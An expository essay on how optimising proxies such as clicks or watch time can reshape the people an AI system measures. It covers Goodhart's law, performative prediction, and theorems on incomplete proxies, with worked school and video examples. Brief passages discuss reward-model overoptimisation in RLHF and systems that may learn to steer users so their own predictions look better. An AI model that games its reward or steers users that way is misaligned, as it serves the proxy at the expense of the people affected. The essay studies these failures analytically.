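# Whether optimising a proxy reshapes the society an AI system serves, and what follows for design

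## What does it mean to optimise a proxy for an objective world?

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a traffic forecast can change the traffic because drivers respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation system predicts that a small cross-country road will be the fastest way out, and many drivers take it, filling the road until it is no longer the fastest. The forecast fitted the traffic when it was made, but became wrong because people acted on it.

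Artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast things about people, such as which video a viewer will watch, which borrower will default, or which answer a user will like. Companies and governments act on these forecasts, which then affect the videos a viewer sees and the interest rate a borrower pays. Economists and sociologists have long asked whether measuring people in this way also changes them. This effect, the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts, is called performativity. The term comes from the philosophy of language. Researchers in fields such as finance were already using it when computer scientists adopted it in 2020 and began to build a formal theory for predictive models.

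Engineers train a system by adjusting it to make a chosen number, called the objective function, as high or as low as they can. For a traffic forecast, this might be the average gap in minutes between predicted and actual journey times. The target is what people actually care about, such as a quick journey home or an evening of videos worth watching. Engineers cannot directly measure whether a video is worth watching, so they substitute something they can count, such as clicks or minutes watched. This substitute is called a proxy. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that every recommender system relies on proxies, and that designers can find better ones but never one identical to the target.

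### The fixed-world assumption

The usual recipe for machine learning is to minimise average error, which textbooks write as

Risk(θ, D) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) over records z drawn from D.

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, z for one record (such as a borrower's finances and whether she repaid), ℓ for the model's error on that record, and D for whatever process in the world produces the records. D does not depend on θ, so in this formulation changing the model can change how well it fits the borrowers but cannot change the borrowers themselves. This is the fixed-world assumption. It treats the world as "objective" in the sense that what the system measures, like a comet's orbit, exists independently of the system and is unaffected by its use.

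Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, connect the assumption with machine learning's origins in pattern recognition, where it is harmless. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 however a classifier labels it. The assumption is also useful in practice, because past records are a guide to future cases only if much the same process produces both. If D is fixed, an engineer can compare many candidate models on one stored dataset without deploying any of them. If each model changed D, the surest way to learn how a model performs would be to deploy it and measure the results.

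### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recounts the origin of his well-known warning about using statistics for control. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many of them steered by the quantity of money instead. Each picked the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He says he meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

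Part of what Goodhart saw would happen even if nobody reacted to the bank's choice. When a bank picks the steadiest of several measures, it picks one that was steady partly by luck, so that measure tends to be less steady afterwards. But this effect would only bring the chosen measure back level with the others, and Goodhart was struck that it became the worst of them.

The wording most people know came in 1997 from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above.)

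The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point at a conference in Hungary in 1974, usually cited from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted the corruption of the indicator and the distortion of the process as two laws. His example of the first was Chicago, where people trusted the census and suspected the vote count, although the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He explained that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for anything that mattered. Soviet nail factories illustrate the second law. They made the largest nails when planners judged them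 by the weight of their output and the smallest when planners counted items, so the indicator changed what they produced without anyone having to falsify a figure. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### Three troubles under one name

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the term "Goodhart's law" ambiguous because writers now use it for so many things, and they split it into four mechanisms. A coarser division, by what goes wrong between the number and the world, is enough here, and a bank that scores loan applicants can illustrate each part.

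A proxy can omit things, as when the bank records whether a borrower repaid but not whether she went without heating to do it. Even if nobody reacts to the score, selecting hard on an incomplete measure favours errors in the measure as well as the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest case as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. If goal and noise are independent bell curves of equal width, an applicant who scores 2 points above average is, on expectation, only 1 point above average in what the bank cares about. Selection still helps, though less than the scores suggest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result in which very large gaps between proxy and goal can be common enough, relative to variation in the goal, that the top scores are mostly errors and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points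 out that a correlation in past records does not guarantee that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, but it does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful.

People can also game a proxy, as when loan applicants learn what the bank looks at and rearrange their finances to suit. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses what happens when a statistician fits a model to past data that nobody had gamed, then publishes the model. Suppose that the score awards β points per unit of some feature, and that faking a units of it costs the applicant (c/2)a². Her net gain, βa − (c/2)a², is largest at a = β/c, which inflates her score by β²/c. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore quadruples the inflation. If all applicants have the same costs, they inflate their scores by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract it from every score and predict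 as well as before. The applicants still bear the cost of faking but no longer gain from it. In this model, faking does not change how likely an applicant is to repay.

The remaining problem is that a proxy can change what it measures. In their survey's running example of a bank, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that customers with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which make default more likely. The defaults are real, and no one has manipulated the measure. For this reason, they insist that performativity is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, since the drivers leaving the concert were not manipulating a measure either.

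The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Recording more about borrowers helps with omissions, and correcting for faked information helps with gaming. But even a complete and honest record of defaults would include the effects of the bank's own decisions. To account for those effects, the bank needs to model its influence on borrowers, and the survey suggests predicting default separately for each interest rate. Disputes about school rankings and predictive policing involve the same ambiguity, because a change in the figures may reflect a change in reporting or a change in what happens in schools and on the streets.

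### The argument before AI

The oldest version of this argument comes from Oskar Morgenstern. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, his 1928 thesis held that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the predicted outcome. He thought this problem was fundamental to predicting social events and did not arise in predicting natural ones.

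The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, drew the same line, noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank insolvent. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes behaviour which makes it true. (A footnote names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", of which the concert traffic is an example.) He worried that such a prophecy produces misleading evidence, because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof that he was right all along. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers had little choice but to take work from employers facing a strike,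 and the unionists' belief then had facts to support it. The records of a union that kept excluding Black workers would not have revealed that exclusion was causing the strikebreaking. Merton could tell because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black members.

Acting on a forecast can change nature as well as society, so the line between them is less sharp than Morgenstern and Merton made it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. The forecast doesn't affect the wind, but enough windmills in one area will slow it and make the model inaccurate. The important distinction is whether somebody acts on the number in a way that affects what it measures. There are many more ways to affect people, since they can read the forecast themselves.

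In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas used the problem to criticise how economists of his day compared policies. They modelled the economy with an equation of the form yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ), where y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data and ε is random shocks. To compare policies, they changed x and held F and θ fixed. Lucas objected that F and θ summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect policy to be. For example, households spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last, so a spending parameter estimated while incomes fluctuated at random will mislead a government that plans a permanent rise. *Goodhart's law* accepts that this is the core of Goodhart's point, but adds that the authorities react too, and may ignore manipulation of a target they have set so that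 they can announce a success.

Lucas also agreed that the models forecast well, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating them and adjusting them towards recent data. This accuracy is no evidence that the models' underlying structure would survive a change of policy. The same is true of any system whose owners retrain it often. It can be accurate every week while changing the people it describes, because each week's data already include the effects it had the week before.

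In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that classifying people can change what it is to be a certain kind of person. He calls the people whom the human sciences classify "moving targets" because investigation changes them, and the classification then has to change to keep up. He named this the looping effect. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, at first in patients with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the mean was 17. Therapists had come to expect more personalities and drew them out, while clinics, training weekends and television talk shows spread the expectation. Hacking's loop includes institutions and experts as well as the label and the people it is applied to. He acknowledges a rival view that treatments, rather than ideas, change people. A similar doubt applies to a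 credit score, which raises a borrower's interest payments only if a bank acts on it.

### Three claims

People can easily conclude much more from cases like these than the cases support. At least three different claims are involved, and each needs different evidence.

The weak claim is that deploying an optimised system changes the people and institutions it measures. A navigation company could test this by computing forecasts every day but showing them to drivers only on randomly chosen days. If the recommended road were slower on the days drivers saw the forecast, that would support the claim. If a lender varied its interest rates at random and borrowers defaulted equally often at every rate, that would count against the claim for lending, because a credit score affects borrowers most directly through the interest rate. A rise in clicks after a video service retrains its recommender does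 not settle the question, since the recommender may only have become better at finding what viewers already liked.

The directional claim is that the change tends towards whatever the objective rewards. The Soviet nails fit this claim. For an AI system, an experiment could test it by randomly assigning users to a feed that ranks posts by the replies they attract or one that shows posts in order of time. The claim would gain support if the first group came to write more posts of the kind that attract replies, and kept doing so after the ranking stopped. The road out of the concert counts against the claim, because the forecast's objective was accuracy, but it changed the traffic in a way that made it less accurate.

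The strong claim is that the objective, more than ownership, law or culture, determines the social arrangements that develop around the system. It would gain support if platforms with different owners, in countries with different laws, adopted the same objective and then acquired the same kinds of producers, habits and intermediaries. It would lose support if one company used the same objective in two countries and the arrangements differed as the laws did. Clean comparisons are hard to find because owners and laws can also influence the objective. Hildebrandt argues that those who pay for recommender systems want sales or advertising revenue first, that this shapes the choice of proxy, and that law shapes the markets in which they operate. If she is right, an observer who sees a society and an objective change together still has to work out whether the owners or the law caused both changes.

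## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

Time, money and attention are limited, so a school that spends more hours on what an examiner counts has fewer left for everything else. This is the simplest reason to expect the directional claim to hold, and economists first worked it out for human employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In the paper's model, a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others, so the case for rewarding a task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. The best contract can even be a fixed wage with no bonus.

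A teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, but an AI system has no such default because its designers train it by optimising a score. It therefore matters what happens if they keep optimising it.

### A limited budget and an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Their examples for a content recommender are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. True utility, U, and cost, C, both rise whenever any attribute rises, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. The designer gives a "robot" (their word for any AI system) a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

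The first theorem states that if this process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any more of an uncounted attribute were left, the robot could remove a little of it without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high. The second theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls below any level one cares to name:

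- For every level u, the affordable states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, anyone who moves far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or arrives somewhere bad.
- At least one uncounted attribute has a low enough floor.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum, and each sensitivity shrinks steadily towards zero as the attribute grows.

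### A worked example

Suppose a new school has 100 hours of teaching to allocate. It spends *a* hours on skills the exam tests and *b* hours on everything else, so *a* + *b* ≤ 100. True utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*. The school starts with 10 hours of each and 80 hours unused.

| Tested hours (a) | Other hours (b) | True utility |
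|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.61 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | −2.30 |

Until a reaches 90, the extra hours come out of unused time, so nobody loses anything. After that, each extra hour comes out of b. The first of these adds about 1/90 to utility through a and removes about 1/10 through b. The first 80 extra hours raise utility by 2.20, and the next nine cancel that gain. From there, utility falls without limit as b approaches zero.

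Inspectors visiting the school at any point on the way from 10 to 90 would have found the proxy and true utility rising together. Even a perfect measure of true utility would have given no warning. The two rose together because the school had spare hours, so early success does not show that a proxy is safe. Checking whether the growth still uses slack or has begun to take from something else would be more informative.

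Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall when they simulated their recommender. True utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Optimising the proxy eventually left utility below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy counted. The loss is limited in this case, however, because maximising the sum of two attributes still gives a total utility of about 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20.

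### Neth's criticism

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

The theorem is too weak to show that optimisation is ruinous in practice. It establishes that optimisation would be ruinous if some floor were low enough, but not that real floors are that low. If the law required the school to spend at least 5 hours on untested subjects, full optimisation would end at a = 95 and b = 5. Utility would then be 6.16, well above the starting 4.61. This also limits the theorem's support for the strong claim. Laws and professional norms set many of the floors, so two schools with the same proxy could have very different outcomes.

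Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Neth thinks proxies can plainly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The school is an example of this. Scoring timetables by the product ab ranks them in the same order as ln a + ln b, but the product cannot fall below zero. The endless fall in the table therefore depends on the choice of scale, although the pupils are served equally badly on either scale.

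He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one uncounted attribute above its floor. In that case, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some uncounted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. In that case, maximising the proxy leaves true utility below its starting point. With the 5-hour legal minimum, the school satisfies only Minimal Balance. Its true utility ends 1.66 short of the 7.82 that an even split would give, but still higher than it began. If the minimum were half an hour, true utility would end at 3.91 and Actual Balance would hold as well.

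Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the first theorem already shows that optimisation pushes uncounted attributes to their minimum. The main dispute is whether the present world is balanced enough that losing one of these attributes entirely would outweigh any gain elsewhere. Neth finds this plausible where the uncounted attributes contribute a lot to value. It is less plausible where the starting point is very poor, as in a school that teaches almost nothing. Neither condition can be used to predict when the loss would happen, because the model puts no limits on the speed or route of optimisation.

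A proxy that includes everything people value can still be unsafe if it weighs those things wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings, its best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. Similarly, if the school's proxy were 99 ln a + ln b, its maximum would be at a = 99 and b = 1, which is slightly worse than the start. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but leave open how often training would produce them.

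### A check from medicine

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework paid general practices for meeting measured targets, and its results offer some evidence of how much uncounted work suffers. The systematic review *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* reports that the recorded processes of rewarded care improved after one year, compared with earlier trends. By the third year, the simpler processes were no longer consistently better than those trends would have predicted. The review found no strong evidence of any effect on unrewarded care after one year, but some evidence of small declines by the third.

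The declines fit the model in direction and delay, but they are much smaller than a fall to the minimum. One possible reason is that doctors have duties and habits that no payment scheme created, and these limit the decline. Another is that the payments were a mild form of optimisation compared with training a system on a single number.

### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to limit the robot's impact by forbidding it to change any uncounted attribute. In the school example, b would stay at 10, a would stop at 90, and every gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But the school would never reach the even split, because the rule also forbids moving hours into b. The remedy also assumes that a robot can hold steady many things that its designer could not list, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is hard.

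The second remedy is to update the proxy. The designer inspects the world at regular intervals and either supplies a new proxy or switches the robot off. Inspections alone don't guarantee improvement, because a robot could wreck an uncounted attribute between them for a tiny gain in a counted one. The guarantee therefore assumes an efficient robot, which takes from uncounted attributes only what it can use for counted ones. At each inspection, the designer should choose a proxy that counts the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. With 90 tested hours and 10 others, the sensitivities are 1/90 and 1/10, so the proxy should switch to b, the other hours. The robot would then move hours back, and the designer should stop it when the split is even. The guarantee also requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with the inspections and leave the designer free to intervene.

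Combining the remedies gives the strongest result, but it needs the assumptions of both. In each round, the proxy counts only the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds all the others fixed, and the world converges on the best feasible state.

Neth objects that finding the sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and true utility, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He also considers relying on decision theory's axioms of consistent preference, but a system can satisfy them while pursuing something terrible. He is more sympathetic to what he calls chill optimisation, which means pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and trying to build a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but even that can be hard to judge because harms may arrive late or have other causes.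 Institutions may also have legal reasons to carry on. In the school, a delay of nine hours' worth of optimisation would be enough to lose everything gained.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a different model to support limiting optimisation. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The basic version assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they also consider a case where outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy to some limited degree improves on the starting point. The proof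 doesn't provide a practical method for finding that degree.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated updating of the proxy on small language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model, the proxy, to predict which answers people prefer, then trains a language model to score well on it. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters. After each round, they collected new preferences on the language model's latest answers and retrained the proxy. The gap between the proxy and the simulated raters narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

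The most reliable method pooled all the preference data and restarted the language model from its original version in every round. Models that carried on from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. Nobody can restore a school system or a town's newspapers from a saved copy, as designers can with a model, so updating may work less well for societies than it did in the simulation. The simulated raters' tastes also stayed the same, whereas real people's tastes might change in response to the answers they see.

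### Which parts of social life would suffer

The model adds to the directional claim by predicting that losses should fall on things that people value, that the proxy omits, and that compete for resources with the things it measures. A recommender trained on viewing time should put more pressure on people's sleep than on the colour of their curtains. The prediction is weaker when something the proxy omits supports something it measures. If a friendly community keeps users coming back, for example, destroying it would also reduce viewing time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's cost function excludes such cases, because it assumes that reducing any attribute always frees resources for the others.

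The model assumes that the robot can change the world, so it takes the weak claim for granted. Nobody in the model reacts to what the robot does. The teachers do not protest or coach pupils for the exam, parents do not move their children elsewhere, and no one comes to value tested skills more because the school teaches little else. Neth lists strategic interaction among the things the model still omits. The theorem therefore concerns how an optimiser divides a fixed budget among people whose values stay the same.

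## How can a prediction change the thing it predicts?

When people react to forecasts, it is not obvious that any published forecast can be right. Morgenstern thought that economic forecasts with enough authority could not be right. A quarter of a century later, work by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and by Herbert Simon on elections showed that he had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which change nothing because nobody acts on them, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast could still come true.

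Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple case to show that a forecast can come true even when publishing it changes the result. Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share she receives once voters have heard it. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Because her actual share must also lie between 0 and 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0 or positive at ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the difference must equal zero for some ŷ between 0 and 1, and that forecast comes true.

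Suppose some voters rally to whoever seems to be losing, so that R(ŷ) = 0.75 − 0.25ŷ. If a newspaper forecasts 70% for a candidate, she gets 57.5%. If it forecasts 50%, she gets 62.5%. If it forecasts 60%, she gets 60%.

The result guarantees that at least one accurate forecast exists, but there may be several. Merton's solvent bank survives or fails depending on which outcome its depositors expect. A forecaster they trust could predict either outcome and be right, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

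### The distribution map

Machine learning complicates the problem in two ways. A bank or a video service makes a separate prediction for each person, and even its best model makes errors. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper that introduced performative prediction to computer science, handled both with one change to the usual recipe. They replaced the fixed source of data, D, with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that the world produces after someone deploys the model with settings θ. The error that matters is then the performative risk:

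PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The settings now appear twice, once because they determine the predictions and once because they influence the people predicted.

The sensitivity, ε, measures how strong that influence is. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' settings. W is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the records in one dataset must move to turn it into the other. If ε = 0, deploying a different model doesn't change the data, so the fixed-world assumption holds.

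"Best model" can now mean two things. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model better fits the data produced by deploying θₛ, so that θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over θ. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. The two definitions are equivalent when deploying a model does not change the data.

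### A worked example

A platform displays videos more prominently if it predicts that people will watch them for longer, and the prominent display itself increases watch time. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) also uses this example.

Suppose a video service forecasts how many minutes people will watch a new series each evening, using one number, θ, for everybody. Viewers average 10 + 0.5θ minutes, so each extra minute in the forecast adds half a minute through better placement. Their variance is 25 − θ, for θ below 25, because a heavily promoted series draws more uniform viewing. With squared error as the loss,

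PR(θ) = (10 − 0.5θ)² + (25 − θ).

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the average viewer. The second is the spread among viewers, which no single-number forecast can capture.

| Deployed forecast | Average minutes watched | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 10 | 16.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 7.5 | 9.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
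| 22 | 21 | 3 | 4 |

The average of any dataset is the single number that predicts it with the lowest squared error. A service that starts with a forecast of 0 minutes therefore retrains to 10, then 15, then 17.5, halving the remaining distance to 20 each time. When the forecast is 20, viewers watch 20 minutes on average, so retraining returns the same model. This forecast is therefore stable, and its risk is 5.

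The forecast that minimises risk is 22 minutes. It is 1 minute too high on average, which adds 1 to the risk, but it also makes the viewers more alike, which reduces the variance from 5 to 3. The total risk falls to 4.

An engineer at the stable point would see no sign of this. If she tested a forecast of 22 on the data collected under 20, its error would be (22 − 20)² + 5 = 9, against 5 for the current model, and she would reject it. If somebody deployed 22 anyway, the new data would average 21 minutes and the forecast would look 1 minute too high. Retraining would lower it to 21, then 20.5, and continue towards 20.

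Data from a stable point can therefore never refute the model that produced them, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. An engineer can easily check stability by refitting the model to the current data. To certify an optimum, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, she would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce. Finding an optimum also requires much stricter assumptions, according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), and most research has concentrated on stability.

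### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk to show that a company has two ways to predict well. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning reduces the first part by fitting people as they are now. Steering reduces the part in brackets by moving people to where the model's error is lower. For a switch from 20 to 22, the first part is 9 and the second is 4 − 9 = −5. The switch raises the company's error on current viewers by 4, but changing those viewers lowers the error by 5.

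The example also shows the difference between the weak claim and the directional one. Retraining from 0 to 20 doubled average viewing and cut the variance from 25 to 5, a far larger change than the last step to 22. But retraining responded only to the average. If promotion had made viewers more varied, with a variance of 25 + θ, retraining would have taken the same path to 20 and left a variance of 45. The optimum would then have been 18, below the stable point instead of above it. Ordinary retraining can therefore change people a great deal without tending to make them more predictable, whereas minimising the performative risk does tend to make them more predictable.

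Steering people towards more predictable outcomes can make groups less alike. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with biased coins, which can stand for two groups of people answering a yes-or-no question. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other would say yes if nobody made a forecast, and each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% moves the result 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and both come true. The optimal forecasts are about 83% and 17%. They overshoot the results, which are about 77% and 23%, but they have a lower squared error because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

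A company can find the optimum by live experiment, without knowing the distribution map. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) contrasts this approach with fitting a model to past data. If a video service promoted a series to some viewers as it would under a prediction of 20, and to others as it would under a prediction of 22, it would record errors of 5 and 4. It might then keep 22 because the error is lower, without anyone intending to make viewers more uniform. Some systems may also learn to exploit their influence during training, which is a separate mechanism.

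### When does retraining settle?

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β.

Both γ and β describe the loss function. Its slope with respect to the model's settings, θ, measures how quickly, and in which direction, the loss on a record changes as the settings change. The smoothness, β, limits how much that slope can change when the record changes by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is the loss's minimum curvature, so the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best-fitting model.

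The proof compares two deployed models that are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes computed from those data differ by at most εβ. Because slopes rise by at least γ per unit, the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ apart. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

For squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the video example, if viewing times follow a bell curve and forecasts stay between 0 and 24, ε is at most about 0.71. The theorem therefore guarantees that the distance to 20 shrinks by at least 29% each round. The distance in fact halves each round, because the change in variance doesn't affect the retrained forecast.

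Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most one half and 0 when it is higher. A forecaster who starts by predicting 0 observes 1 and retrains to predict 1, then observes 0 and retrains to predict 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable forecast exists because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes one half.

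Institutions create such jumps whenever they act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin's public schools, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Graduation rates jump at that threshold. Farina and Perdomo prove that a form of stability is still possible despite such jumps, however people respond, if the forecaster may use a mixture of models instead of a single one. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on all the data that the mixture produced.

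Retraining on all past data, rather than only the latest round, achieves this in the alternating example. The forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and approach one half. The outcomes still alternate between 1 and 0, so a forecast of one half is right on average but wrong by a half every time. This kind of stability rules out a runaway loop in the model, but the outcomes it predicts can keep alternating.

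Hardt's 2026 paper deals with cases where a prediction's influence is too strong for the original theorem to apply. He assumes that each outcome has a part the model cannot affect, such as a video's underlying quality, and calls this part the stable signal. In the worked example, the signal is 10 minutes and the feedback strength is 0.5, so the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes. The first three forecasts, 0, 10 and 15, are enough to calculate this. The step from 10 to 15 is half as long as the step from 0 to 10, so the feedback strength is 0.5, and the service could then jump straight to 20.

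If each forecast minute added two minutes of viewing, repeated retraining from a forecast of 0 would give forecasts of 10, 30, 70 and so on without limit. Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions. With a penalty of 4θ² added to the loss, the forecast would go from 0 to 2, 2.8 and 3.12 and settle at about 3.33. This would underestimate the minutes viewed. But if the service forecasts many series and the feedback is equally strong for all of them, the forecasts settle in proportion to their underlying signals, so the better series still rank higher.

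This result gives some reason to doubt that feedback must overwhelm the original signal, but it depends heavily on equal feedback. Suppose two series would hold viewers for 10 and 12 minutes on their own merits. With a feedback strength of 0.5 for both, they settle at 20 and 24 minutes. If the second gains only 0.2 minutes per forecast minute, perhaps because its artwork is dull, it settles at 15. The weaker series then ends up ahead, even though both forecasts match the data. The result also assumes that the original signal is stable, so it doesn't apply to viewers whose tastes change because of what they watch.

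### How much can a platform steer?

The theory takes the weak claim as its starting point, since D(θ) assumes that deployment may change the data. How much it does so in practice is a matter for measurement. Hardt and colleagues define a company's performative power as the most it could change people, on average, by any action open to it:

P = the maximum over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

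Here z(u) is the current data about person u, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, and "dist" is the measure of difference the investigator chooses, such as the difference in minutes spent watching radical content. E denotes an average over chance. P is the largest effect that any action could have, so an experiment on a single action gives a lower bound on P.

By steering, a company can gain at most a constant times P, its performative power. A company with no performative power can do no better by steering than by learning, just as a seller in a perfectly competitive market has to take the price as given. In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalised predictions increase that power, and two companies offering perfect substitutes have none. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, but the result counts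 against the strong claim. Two companies could minimise the same loss function and affect their users very differently because only one has a competitor.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in online search. They built a browser extension that randomly altered results pages before they became visible, for instance by swapping the first and second results or hiding the advertisements. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, about 99% of them on Google. They discarded each participant's first four days of data in case knowing they were in a study initially changed how people behaved.

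The result that Google had ranked first received a click in 43% of searches when it stayed there and in 24% when it moved down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by 63%. In searches that also brought up a box of shopping offers, the top result received 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place with the box and advertisements above it than when it came first with neither above it. Moving the top result down one place had a larger effect on Bing than on Google, although the Bing estimate rests on few searches.

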